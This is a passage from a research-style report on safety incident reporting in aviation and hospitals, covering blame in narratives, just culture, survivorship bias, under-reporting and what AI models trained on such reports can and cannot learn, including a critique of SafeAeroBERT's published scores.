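A smaller American study, *When Safety Event Reporting Is Seen as Punitive* (Feeser, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), found less blame. Three experts read 513 reports that staff at one university health system filed in the first half of 2019. They coded a report as punitive if it seemed to blame an individual, and a quarter did. These reports focused more than the others on communication, employee behaviour, procedures and staff competence. The study's subtitle, "I've been PSN-ed!", uses the name of the reporting system, Patient Safety Net, as a verb for being reported.

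The British and American studies measured blame differently and in different settings, so the gap between 45% and 25% does not mean that American staff blame each other less. The British researchers counted any judgement of fault in the text, including fault by a group, while the American experts judged whether the report as a whole blamed an individual.

Two invented narratives show how much the wording can matter. Both describe the same event, in which a patient receives a blood thinner twice. A ward nurse might write:

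> The patient came up from the emergency department at 19:40. The emergency nurse had already given the evening dose of blood thinner and failed to tell us. I gave the dose on our chart at 20:00. Emergency staff need to hand over properly.

The emergency nurse might write:

> I gave the evening dose at 18:00 and recorded it on our computer, which the ward staff cannot see. I was looking after nine patients and left the dose out of my phone handover. The ward nurse gave it again at 20:00.

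The accounts do not contradict each other, and both nurses may be honest. An analyst with only the ward nurse's report would probably code the cause as poor communication by staff. An analyst with only the emergency nurse's report could code it as incompatible records or a heavy workload. A safety-advisory AI that retrieved the first account might recommend handover training, and one that retrieved the second might recommend connecting the two record systems. If a developer trained a model to assign responsibility, the answer treated as correct would depend on which nurse had filled in the form.

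This problem is harder to fix than missing reports. A hospital could use an independent count to estimate how many double doses went unreported, but the count would not show why the handover failed.

### Does protection from punishment improve reporting?

The usual remedy is a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment. *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting & Assessment* (2006), guidance for European air traffic control, holds that very few unsafe acts are deliberate, but that those few, such as sabotage or reckless rule-breaking, deserve sanctions. Supporters argue that removing the fear of punishment brings in more reports and more honest ones.

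Several before-and-after comparisons support the first half of that argument. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft. Reports fell sharply after it withdrew immunity about a year in, and it eventually abandoned the scheme. When NASA took over incident reporting in 1976, reports rose about tenfold. Eisenbraun took both claims from congressional testimony, most of it by people who wanted to keep immunity. The FAA's 1975 programme had also waived punishment, so the tenfold rise may be due more to NASA's independence than to immunity.

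Denmark changed its law on flight safety reporting in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes the new system as compulsory, confidential and strictly non-punitive, with penalties for anyone who breaks the confidentiality. According to a paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, flight reports rose by more than 75% over the next two years, and the authorities began to receive kinds of air traffic reports that people had not filed before. The law changed the duty to report, the protection for reporters and the types of report at the same time, so protection may account for only part of the increase.

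ATSAP produced an even larger increase in reports from American controllers. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, reports that controllers sent ASRS at most 1,689 reports a year between 2001 and 2009. In 2010, after ASRS began receiving copies of ATSAP reports, it got 8,474 that way. The director of ASRS put the controllers' share of all reports at about 1% before the change and 10% after it, although the later share appears to be nearer 15% based on the article's own totals. ASRS officials also found the new reports more candid and detailed.

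Controllers could already report to NASA in confidence before ATSAP, so confidentiality alone cannot explain the jump. ATSAP also had a labour agreement, a secure website and local committees that investigated each report and tried to resolve it. Controllers had filed an even larger share of reports in the early years of ASRS, at 44.5% of the first 14,000 or so. An analyst using a corpus that spans these decades could therefore easily mistake large swings in how often controllers describe events for changes in what went wrong.

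None of these comparisons includes an independent count of incidents. Danish flying probably didn't suddenly become 75% more dangerous, and controllers probably didn't start making five times as many mistakes, so people almost certainly reported a larger share of events. But the figures don't show which kinds of event accounted for the increase.

There is much less evidence on whether protection makes accounts more honest. The most detailed is from *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare, 2007), a two-year study of an unnamed organisation with 1,400 employees, 400 of them front-line operators. At first, operators had to report incidents to their line managers, who usually responded with a warning or retraining. About six months in, the organisation let them report in confidence to safety staff who were operators themselves. The researchers interviewed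 staff before and after the change and compared the incident reports.

Under the old system, operators who feared punishment still reported their errors because they knew someone else would probably discover them. They confessed quickly and said as little as possible, which satisfied the manager and closed the case. One operator admitted, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and said that the line manager had encouraged this. The manager had assumed a single cause, and the operator did not correct the assumption because it suited the front-line staff.

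After the change, operators filed more reports. The safety staff's investigations listed more contributing factors and contained fewer phrases such as "the operator should have". Operators said they filed more reports mainly because they could now make a difference, and secondarily because they no longer faced punishment. This fits the finding from the Army brigade, where a tolerant climate had not been enough to produce reports.

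The study covers one organisation with no comparison group, gives no figures for the increase, and comes from researchers who worked closely with the new safety staff. The investigators changed along with the rules, so the richer explanations may reflect what the new staff asked and wrote as much as what operators were willing to admit. More candid reports also may not make anyone safer. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, a critique of plans to keep some evidence from safety investigations confidential, notes that reviews have repeatedly found little evidence that incident reporting has improved patient safety.

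Even a successful reform can mislead a model. If an incident corpus included this organisation's reports from both periods, individual error would seem to become less important and organisational causes more important from the month of the changeover, even if the work was as dangerous as before.

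## Which outcomes leave no record?

Even the most trusted reporting system depends on someone being able to write a report after the event. Incident databases therefore contain many accounts of emergencies that ended well and few from crews whose recovery failed. Studying only the reported cases risks an error called survivorship bias.

### Wald's bombers

The usual illustration is a Second World War story. American commanders noticed that bombers returned with many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they planned to armour the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, told them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit there were the ones that had not returned.

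In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman compares the story with the surviving documents and finds little evidence for its best parts. Wald's memoranda are technical and contain no advice about armour. But W. Allen Wallis, who worked in the same research group, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts where returning planes had the most hits, and that Wald had devised methods for estimating how vulnerable each part was.

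Those methods appear in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of the wartime memoranda. In one invented example, 400 bombers set out and 359 return. Of those that return, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumes that gunfire brought down all 41 missing planes, and that earlier hits do not make a plane easier to bring down.

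The first unknown is q, the chance that a plane survives a single hit. To find it, Wald imagined that the enemy had fired harmless dummy bullets. If 17% of all the planes sent out returned with one hit, then 0.17/q is the share that would have taken exactly one dummy bullet. For two hits the divisor is q², and so on. Every plane except the 240 untouched ones (60%) took at least one hit, so these shares must add up to 40%:

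0.170/q + 0.072/q² + 0.030/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 0.4

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, which means one hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time. To compare parts of the plane, Wald assumed that shots strike each part in proportion to its area. The engines make up 26.9% of the area but have only 19.3% of the holes on returning planes, so the chance of surviving a hit there is 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269, or about 0.61.

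| Part | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 2% |

The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines but is far less vulnerable. Nobody could work this out from the holes alone. Wald also needed the number of planes sent out and an assumption about where shots land on all planes, including the lost ones. Without that assumption, he could only put an upper limit on how vulnerable a part was. An analyst with a database of near misses usually lacks both, because nobody has counted the encounters or knows what crews did in the ones that never reached the database.

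### Saved flights in one file, lost flights in another

ASRS leaves out most of the worst outcomes by design, because NASA passes accident reports to the authorities. Under the FAA's regulation on the use of ASRS reports, accidents are "wholly excluded" from the programme, and the FAA's circular lets the agency use accident reports in enforcement actions. A pilot who reports an accident to NASA therefore gains no immunity and may give the FAA evidence for such an action.

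In US aviation, an accident generally means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. ASRS can therefore still contain failed attempts to recover that had milder outcomes, such as a plane that slid off a runway and stopped in the grass with little damage, but it has very few in which people died.

Accident files have the opposite gap. Investigators open one after a recovery has failed, so it contains no flights on which another crew did the same thing and landed safely. Pilots write near-miss narratives from memory, while investigators write accident reports from flight recorders, wreckage and interviews. A model trained on both may mistake differences between pilots' and investigators' writing for differences between near misses and accidents.

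In hospitals, an error that nobody catches in time may leave no incident report. A patient who notices a wrong pill can tell the nurse, who can report it, but one who swallows it and deteriorates may just seem to be getting sicker. Hospitals in the 2012 inspection had no incident reports on four patients who bled to death after taking blood thinners.

### NASA's search for resilient behaviour

Some safety researchers want to learn from what people do well, an approach called Safety-II. ASRS looks like a good source for this because most of its narratives end with the crew getting out of trouble. In *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Matthews (2025) used a language model to find examples of resilient behavior in 254,126 of these narratives from January 1988 to December 2024. The model was a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, small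 enough to fit in a laptop's memory.

The prompt instructed the model to act as an aviation expert with a background in human factors. The model had to quote any description of resilient behaviour by the pilot or controller and sort the quotations into four categories, or return an empty list if it found none. The prompt included two sample sentences for each category.

| Category | Example in the prompt, paraphrased | Total found |
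|---|---|---|
| Respond | Levelling off after a collision-avoidance alert | 146,517 |
| Learn | Resolving to ask for clarification next time | 101,816 |
| Monitor | Checking the temperature and the wings for ice | 48,359 |
| Anticipate | Carrying extra fuel because of forecast storms | 244 |

It is unclear whether the totals count quotations or reports. The model then condensed the quotations into ten themes per category, merging results from batches when there were too many to process at once. Communication with air traffic control came up in almost every comparison, for both airline and private flights. "Following procedures and checklists" was a theme only for airline flights, which Matthews attributes to airline training.

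The paper reports no check of the model's choices against human coding, and no count of how many reports support each theme. Some themes are plainly not examples of resilience, such as failure to follow controllers' instructions and loss of control, which the model lists as responses to runway events. "Overconfidence and arrogance" appears under learning, which makes more sense if pilots were describing a fault they had recognised in themselves. A stronger model would probably sort the quotations better, but it would still be limited to the same reports.

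The model found 244 examples of anticipation and 600 times as many responses, but this doesn't mean that pilots rarely plan ahead. The model may have classified some planning as monitoring. Successful anticipation also probably prevents incidents, so there is nothing to report when, for example, a crew carries extra fuel and waits out a storm.

The larger problem is deciding which behaviour helped. Matthews describes the aim as understanding the positive actions that averted a worse outcome. The study can show that crews who recovered often talked to controllers, but crews also do so on most airline flights, including some that crash. To find out whether talking more, or sooner, improved their chances, researchers would need to know how often crews did this when recovery failed.

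### A manoeuvre that makes no difference

Suppose crews face 1,000 dangerous encounters. They use a manoeuvre, M, in 900 of them and do something else in the other 100. Either way they save 95% of the flights, so M makes no difference. The near-miss file will contain 855 encounters with M and 95 without it, so M appears in 90% of the recoveries. An AI that looks for what successful crews have in common would probably recommend it.

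The 90% reflects only how often crews use M. It would hardly change if M were useful, or even dangerous, as the other two rows of this table show:

| Effect of M | Saved with M | Saved without M | M's share of near misses | M's share of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 855 of 900 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 90% | 90% |
| Helps | 864 of 900 (96%) | 86 of 100 (86%) | 91% | 72% |
| Harms | 846 of 900 (94%) | 99 of 100 (99%) | 90% | 98% |

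In the last row, a crew that uses M is six times as likely to crash as one that doesn't (6% against 1%), yet M still appears in nine out of ten near misses. Crews save most flights in all three cases, so near misses make up almost all encounters, and the share of near misses involving M stays close to the share of crews who use it.

The accidents do distinguish the three cases, but an analyst with only the accident file could be just as wrong. When M has no effect, it still appears in 90% of crashes and so looks like a cause. The analyst needs both files to see that M appears in the same share of each. Even then, the comparison works only if pilots and investigators are equally likely to mention M, and if crews don't use M mainly in the hardest encounters. A real database would also lack the events that nobody reported.

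Matthews proposes applying the method next to NTSB accident reports, which would supply some of the failed recoveries. Another proposed source is notes from observers on ordinary flights. American Airlines runs a programme in which trained pilots sit in the cockpit, write down the pressures the crew faces and later code how the crew handled them. Observers could record the planning that prevents incidents, but they can cover only a limited number of flights a year.

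### Near misses as proof of safety

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss, even when the report is accurate. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes experiments in which students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. The manager's ratings were similar after a near miss and a success but significantly different after a failure, even though only chance separated the near miss from the failure.

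In further experiments, people who had information about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. The situation felt less dangerous to them, though their estimate of the probability of failure had not necessarily fallen. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people were revising the odds, but concluded that they were mostly reacting to this feeling of safety. There is a reasonable argument for revising the odds after a near miss, because if nobody knows how often a hazard ends in disaster, each safe outcome is some evidence that it seldom does.

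How a near miss affects people's decisions depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for groups with different levels of expertise. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these two interpretations "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and suggests that they change how bad people expect the consequences to be more than how likely they think a disaster is.

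None of the thousands of encounters that the FAA's software recorded around Reagan National before the crash ended in a collision. A manager could have read that as evidence that pilots reliably kept clear of each other, or as thousands of opportunities for a crash. The wording of an AI summary could push the reader either way. In its prompt, NASA asked only for what crews did well, so the output presents near misses as recoveries. If the experimental results carry over, summaries like these could make a safety manager less inclined to act, even if every quotation in them is accurate. This is a conjecture, because nobody in the experiments read an AI summary.

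### Do near misses and accidents share causes?

Supporters of near-miss reporting answer the survivorship problem with the common cause hypothesis, which holds that near misses and accidents have the same causes. If so, an organisation can learn what causes accidents without waiting for one. The hypothesis goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked in the insurance industry and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes the pyramid he is best known for, in which there are 29 minor injuries and 300 events with no injury for every major injury.

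A ratio of this kind is not evidence that minor and serious accidents share causes. A chemical plant might have 300 harmless slips on wet floors for every explosion, but drying the floors would not prevent the explosion. Wright (2002) reports in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* that the 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book rejected the idea of a common causal pathway because the idea confused the causes of frequency with the causes of severity. Wright also found that earlier studies had not properly tested the hypothesis.

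Wright tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents from one British railway company, divided into those that caused death or injury, those that caused damage, and near misses. Coders assigned the incidents 750 causes in all, from a list of 21 factors. Only three factors differed significantly between severity levels: training, procedures, and knowledge-based errors, which people make when they have to reason through an unfamiliar problem. Wright called this "qualified support" for the hypothesis.

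The study spread 750 codes over 21 factors and three levels of severity, an average of only about 12 per combination, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. The incidents came partly from management reports and partly from a voluntary scheme, and the two may differ in how deeply anyone looked for causes. The factors that did differ matter for safety advice, since better training and clearer procedures are common recommendations.

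Later studies also tend to support the hypothesis. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) examined cases on Dutch railways in which trains passed a stop signal, and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) used 16 reports on serious near misses from France's air accident investigators to map what had contributed to each event and what had protected the aircraft, from the cockpit up to management and regulators. It also found support for common causes, but the way the factors influence one another may differ between accidents, near misses and normal work. Because all 16 reports were about near misses, the study provides only indirect evidence about accidents.

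Individual crashes that followed similar near misses or warnings cannot show how often a near miss predicts an accident. Another crew had made the same mistake shortly before TWA Flight 514 crashed on its way to Dulles, and pilots had reported the hazards around Reagan National before the collision there. People searched for these precedents after the accidents, and nobody searches as hard for near misses that no accident followed.

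On balance, the evidence supports using near misses to find hazards, at least when they closely resemble the accident an organisation wants to prevent. It gives much less support for using them to judge recoveries. If both crews approaching Dulles made the same mistake for the same reasons, those reasons cannot explain why only one crew survived. A model trained on the survivors' reports could correctly recommend clearer approach instructions but still have no sound basis for advising a crew that is already too low.

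## What can a model learn from reports alone?

The number of reports about a hazard depends on how many incidents it causes and how likely each incident is to reach the database. On average,

reports = events × reporting probability

Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, apply this relation to tuberculosis in Brazil, where notification is mandatory but the surveillance system still misses some cases. They point out that a high disease rate with poor reporting can produce the same counts as a low rate with good reporting. Statisticians call the disease rate and the reporting rate unidentifiable in this situation, because more data of the same kind cannot separate them.

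### Two hazards

Suppose hazard A causes 1,000 incidents in a year and 20% of them are reported to the database, while hazard B causes 4,000 and 2% are reported. The database then holds 200 reports about A and 80 about B. Hazard A accounts for 71% of the reports but only 20% of the incidents, and a model trained on the reports would learn the 71% figure. Real reporting rates can differ by more than this, as they did for falls and fluid overload in the 2012 hospital inspection.

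The 280 reports contain no sign of the error, because very different situations would produce the same numbers:

| Incidents of A | Share reported | Incidents of B | Share reported | Reports (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 2% | 200, 80 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 400 | 20% | 200, 80 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 400 | 20% | 200, 80 |

B is four times as common as A in the top row, while A is 25 times as common as B in the bottom row.

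Trends have the same problem. Suppose B causes only 3,000 incidents the following year, but a safety campaign doubles the reporting rate to 4%. Reports about B rise from 80 to 120. A model that tracks reports would warn of a 50% increase in a hazard that has become 25% less frequent.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a voluntary reporting programme for its members, faced this ambiguity in 2025. Its monthly reports fell 30%, from 210 in January to 146 in June, according to AIN's *ACSF* (2025). The foundation suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic might have raised the earlier figures, that flying might have become safer, or that fewer employees were taking part. The article leans towards the last explanation because NASA's ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. This is weak evidence, since ASRS covers much more than charter flying, so its total could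 stay level while charter flights became safer.

### Can more detail separate events from reporting?

Ecologists have a similar problem with museum records of plants, most of which come from places that are easy to reach. Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, consider what would happen if trees were twice as common and collectors were half as likely to record each one. The records would follow the same pattern, so an analyst could not tell the two situations apart "no matter how much data we collect".

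An analyst can still use such records to tell where a species is relatively common if the factors affecting the trees differ from those affecting the collectors, but often the same factors affect both. In southeastern Australia, most people live near the coast, and the daily temperature range also varies with distance from the coast. With only the collectors' records, an analyst can hardly tell whether a species is recorded more often in a place because the climate suits it or because collectors go there more. Fithian and colleagues estimated that a tree near Sydney was about 10,000 times as likely to be in the records as one in the most rugged inland areas.

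Teaching hospitals may be a similar case. Their complex care could cause more harm and also make harm harder to recognise, so a model can't separate the two effects even if its data identify which reports came from teaching hospitals. Stoner and colleagues found that their method could not automatically determine whether a factor influenced the number of cases or their reporting.

Analysts can draw firmer conclusions if they can limit how much reporting rates differ between groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) compares a group's share of the reports about a product or service with its share of the users. Suppose a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users, and its ratio of reports to harm is at most 1.25 times the average. The group must then suffer harm at no less than 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average rate. In data on vaccine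 side effects and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm.

The figure of 1.25 has to come from a source other than the reports. In the example of the two hazards, an incident involving A is ten times as likely to reach the database as one involving B, so the database could contain ten times as many reports about A even if both hazards led to the same number of incidents.

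Duplicate reports of the same event can also provide a clue, because they show how readily people report an event once it has happened. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied city residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees. They proved that a count of distinct reported problems is not enough to work out the reporting rate. They also simulated five kinds of problem that occurred at different frequencies but that residents reported at the same rate, 2 per day. Estimates of that rate based on the volume of reports ranged from 1.2 to 6.0, while estimates that used the duplicates were close to 2.

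Epidemics may be an exception, because an outbreak slows as it runs out of people to infect, and when it slows depends on the true number of infections. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) gives conditions under which researchers can estimate the share of infections reported once an outbreak is past its early growth. But Mielke and Christiansen (2023), in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, used a related model to prove that the usual data on an outbreak are not enough to determine the level of underreporting, even when that level is constant. Near misses between aircraft don't slow in the way outbreaks do, because one close call doesn't reduce the number that can still happen.

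### Why more reports don't help

If the database collected reports about A and B for ten or a hundred years, 71% of them would still be about A. A conventional 95% confidence interval, which allows only for chance, would narrow from 66–77% with 280 reports to 70–73% with 2,800 and 70.9–72.0% with 28,000. The true figure of 20% is far outside all three intervals.

A formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng explains why. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, write it as

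error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the number of events, n is the number of reports, and σ measures how much the events differ from one another. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between the kind of event and whether it enters the data. In a random sample ρ is close to zero. In the example it is about 0.31, so the error is 0.31 × 4.1 × 0.4, or 51 percentage points. Another year of reports increases N and n in the same proportion and leaves all three factors unchanged.

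A bias this large makes the reports almost worthless for estimating A's share. An analyst who picked one incident at random and assumed all the others were like it would have a lower mean squared error (0.16) than one who used the 280 reports (0.26).

Bradley and colleagues found a similar effect in real surveys about COVID-19 vaccination. The Delphi-Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week, yet by May 2021 it overestimated the share of US adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. In April, the large survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. Its error had grown since January, so it also exaggerated the upward trend. The researchers could measure these errors only because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a separate count of doses.

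*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, argues that the survey remained useful for other purposes. It estimates that the survey was as useful as thousands or tens of thousands of random responses a week for deciding how to distribute resources between regions. State-level results partly support this. The survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate correlated poorly with the CDC's in March 2021 (0.31) but fairly well in May (0.78). A biased dataset can therefore be good enough for comparisons, but nobody could have known from the survey alone that the March ranking was poor.

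### Tests on held-out reports

Developers usually test a model on reports held out from training. This detects a model that has memorised its training data, but it cannot detect a bias that affects the whole corpus, because the held-out reports came through the same reporting process.

Suppose a developer holds out 56 of the 280 reports, 40 about A and 16 about B, and the narratives are too vague to tell the hazards apart. A model that always answers "A" scores 71% on this test but would be right for only 20% of all incidents, while one that always answers "B" scores 29% but would be right for 80%. A developer who chooses by test score would therefore pick the model that is less accurate across all incidents. Most real narratives are clearer, so the effect should be smaller, but it would still influence how a model codes ambiguous cases. The developer also can't use held-out reports to find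 out that a model fails on a type of event that nobody reports.

In *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety*, Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 studies that used software to analyse safety texts. More than half used ASRS, and the review lists early detection of safety trends among the main reasons for such work. In one of the studies, a model correctly answered about 70% of questions about ASRS narratives. That result is evidence of how well the model can extract facts from a report, but not of whether a trend in the reports is real.

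### Random and non-random gaps

The harm from a gap depends on why the events are missing. If a computer fault deleted a random tenth of all reports, the remaining collection would be smaller but equally representative. Statisticians call reports lost this way "missing completely at random."

Now suppose that pilots report fewer close passes at night because they are tired, and that nothing else about the encounter affects whether they report it. Statisticians call the missing reports "missing at random", a confusing term meaning that whether a report is missing depends only on something the analyst knows about every event. Radar records the time of each pass, so an analyst could correct the imbalance by giving more weight to the night reports.

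Reports are missing not at random if the chance of a report depends on something about the event that the analyst cannot see. For example, a nurse may not report a patient's bleeding because it looks like part of the illness, or a pilot may not report a violation because it was deliberate. Weighting by time of day would not correct for either. *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data* (2013), a paper on wildlife sightings, concludes that analysts can't recover a species' true distribution from sightings alone unless observers miss animals completely at random.

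The category also depends on what data the analyst has. An incident corpus does not record when or where unreported events happened. Without the radar data, the analyst could not correct even the simple shortage of night reports.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Some organisations have records of every flight or patient but incident reports on only a few of them. Machine-learning researchers call this learning from positive and unlabelled examples. A flight with a report is a positive example, and a flight without one is unlabelled because it may have been uneventful or had an incident that nobody reported.

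A naive developer would treat every unlabelled flight as safe. As Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain, a classifier trained this way estimates the chance of a report and not the chance of an incident. This does little damage if every incident is equally likely to be reported, an assumption called "selected completely at random". In that case

P(report) = c × P(incident)

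for every flight, where c is the reporting probability. The classifier still ranks flights correctly by risk, and dividing its estimates by c gives the true risks. The developer needs an outside estimate of c, or of how common incidents are, from which c follows.

The two hazards violate this assumption. Suppose they occur on different routes with 100,000 flights each. The true risk is 1% on A's route and 4% on B's, but the classifier learns report rates of 0.2% and 0.08%. Dividing both by the average reporting probability of 5.6% gives estimated risks of 3.6% and 1.4%. These estimates look more realistic, but A's route still wrongly appears riskier than B's.

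Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that, in practice, the labelled examples are often the most obvious ones. If an incident is less likely to be reported the more it resembles normal operations, the classifier's estimates will be too low, but its ranking will still be correct. This weaker assumption is plausible for a blood clot that develops over several days, but less plausible for a blatant violation that a pilot conceals for fear of punishment.

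A developer who knows how the reporting probability varies can correct for it, for instance by weighting. None of these methods can work with ASRS alone, because it has no records of uneventful flights to use as unlabelled examples.

### Which questions can reports answer?

| Question | Can reports alone answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does this kind of failure happen? | Yes, if a credible report exists. A lack of reports proves little. |
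| How does it unfold? | Often, from the reporter's point of view |
| What words do people use for it? | Yes, for the people who report |
| How common is it? | No, they give only a rough minimum |
| Is it increasing? | No, unless reporting has stayed the same |
| Which precaution works best? | No |

A single report can be very informative about the first three questions. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 ASRS records about drones, includes one from a pilot who opened a phone app to check for airspace restrictions and found that the service had shut down. The app's link to the FAA website led to an error page. The pilot then checked an aeronautical chart, which did not show a nearby restricted area, and flew over that area. Police officers later came to the pilot's balcony. The narrative shows that the shutdown of an app can lead to an airspace violation,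 describes each step, and contains phrases such as "Enhanced Warning Zone" that a search tool would need to recognise. But it does not show how many other pilots the shutdown misled.

NASA makes the same distinction in its notes to the set. It says that the several thousand altitude deviations reported each year could be more than half of those that occur or only a small fraction. If the reports are accurate and analysts have merged duplicates, the number of reports gives a minimum for the number of events. NASA considers the real strength of the data to be the narratives, which explain what happened and why.

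The absence of reports is much weaker evidence than their presence. If people report 2% of incidents, a hazard that has caused 50 incidents has a 36% chance of never having been reported.

Comparing precautions is even harder, because a precaution can change reporting as well as events. If the campaign in the earlier example caused B to fall from 4,000 incidents to 3,000, it worked, but it would look like a failure because reports rose by half. A manager who punished people for reporting B could reduce the number of reports without preventing any incidents. The drone pilot's report suggests several remedies, such as repairing the link or marking the area on the chart, but doesn't show which would prevent the most violations. Reports from crews who recovered are also subject to survivorship bias.

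NASA once surveyed pilots to try to measure how often incidents happen. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) describes how the survey team consulted ASRS analysts and existing databases to decide which hazards to ask about, then asked pilots how many of these events they had experienced. The team sensibly used reports to identify hazards and the survey to count events. But the reviewers found problems with the survey and advised against using its public data to calculate rates or trends.

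### Can wider knowledge fill the gap?

A general language model is trained on far more text than its incident corpus. It may have learned that hospital staff rarely report fluid overload, or it could retrieve radar counts along with the reports. Even imprecise knowledge of this kind can help. Suppose an analyst knows only that crews report about 20% of incidents of A and between 1% and 4% of incidents of B. The 280 reports then imply about 1,000 incidents of A and between 2,000 and 8,000 of B. That range is too wide for planning a budget, but it shows that B is more common.

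Stoner and colleagues did something similar for tuberculosis. They gave their model a prior (a range of plausible values) for the average reporting rate so that it could separate the reporting rate from the disease rate. Independent studies had estimated that Brazil detected 84% to 91% of cases.

Whether wider knowledge helps a safety-advisory AI depends on where that knowledge comes from. An article that ranks hazards by their number of ASRS reports repeats the bias of the database, and so does a retrieval system that searches only incident reports. A chart review or radar study adds new information, but only about the hazards, places and years it covers. The roughly tenfold difference between the American and Australian hospital studies suggests that reporting rates also don't transfer well between settings.

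Even experts may struggle to supply the right assumptions. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) tested correction methods on violence-related injury data with known true totals. The researchers had to decide how injury rates and reporting varied with age and sex, and based these choices on plots of the true values, which analysts would not have in practice.

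A model may also fail to apply what it has learned. If someone asks it to name the main hazard in a set of 280 reports, the easiest answer is the hazard that appears most often. A correction based on a poor assumption can also be useless. If the model applied a 10% reporting rate to both hazards, it would estimate 2,000 incidents of A and 800 of B, and A's share would still be 71%.

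## What have models learned from aviation and hospital reports?

Most tests of safety-advisory AI measure how closely a model's output matches something people have already written, such as an analyst's coding, an expert panel's explanation or another report from the same database. As with tests on held-out reports, a good result is evidence that the model reads reports well, but not that the reports cover the right hazards. Several published scores are also weaker evidence of good reading than they appear.

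### SafeAeroBERT and ChatGPT

*SafeAeroBERT* (Andrade and Walsh, 2023) describes a language model built for aviation safety reports. The two NASA researchers started with BERT, a general model trained to predict hidden words in a text, and spent about two months training it further on 262,935 ASRS reports and 161,460 NTSB accident reports. They then trained separate versions to recognise whether the aircraft, human factors, procedures or the weather had contributed to an incident. They used NASA's coding as the correct answers and tested each version on 1,000 ASRS reports.

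| Factor | Test reports with this factor | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Accuracy of SafeAeroBERT | Accuracy of ordinary BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 260 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.7% |
| Human factors | 451 | 54.9% | 54.9% | 60.8% |
| Procedures | 146 | 85.4% | 84.5% | 76.6% |
| Weather | 129 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 80.7% |

SafeAeroBERT almost certainly failed to identify a single weather report in its test, although Andrade and Walsh concluded that it beat ordinary BERT on weather and procedures. Only 129 of the 1,000 reports in the weather test involved weather, so a program that always answers "no" would be right 87.1% of the time, which is exactly SafeAeroBERT's score. Its other published scores for weather and aircraft also match those of such a program to three decimal places. On procedures, it did slightly worse than always answering "no".

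The paper also gives a recall of 87.1% for weather, but this appears to be an average of the recall for "yes" and "no" reports, weighted by the number of each. Such an average always equals accuracy. Recall normally means the share of real cases that a model finds, and Andrade and Walsh took their figures as a sign that SafeAeroBERT was good at finding them. Ordinary BERT was less accurate on weather because it sometimes answered "yes" and was often wrong when it did. The researchers mention earlier runs in which SafeAeroBERT did better on every factor, so a fault in this round of training may explain the result.

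Later models could read reports without special training. *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (Tikayat Ray, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, on 9,984 ASRS narratives from 2009 to 2022. The researchers asked it to write a synopsis of each narrative, choose from twelve human factors and name whoever was responsible.
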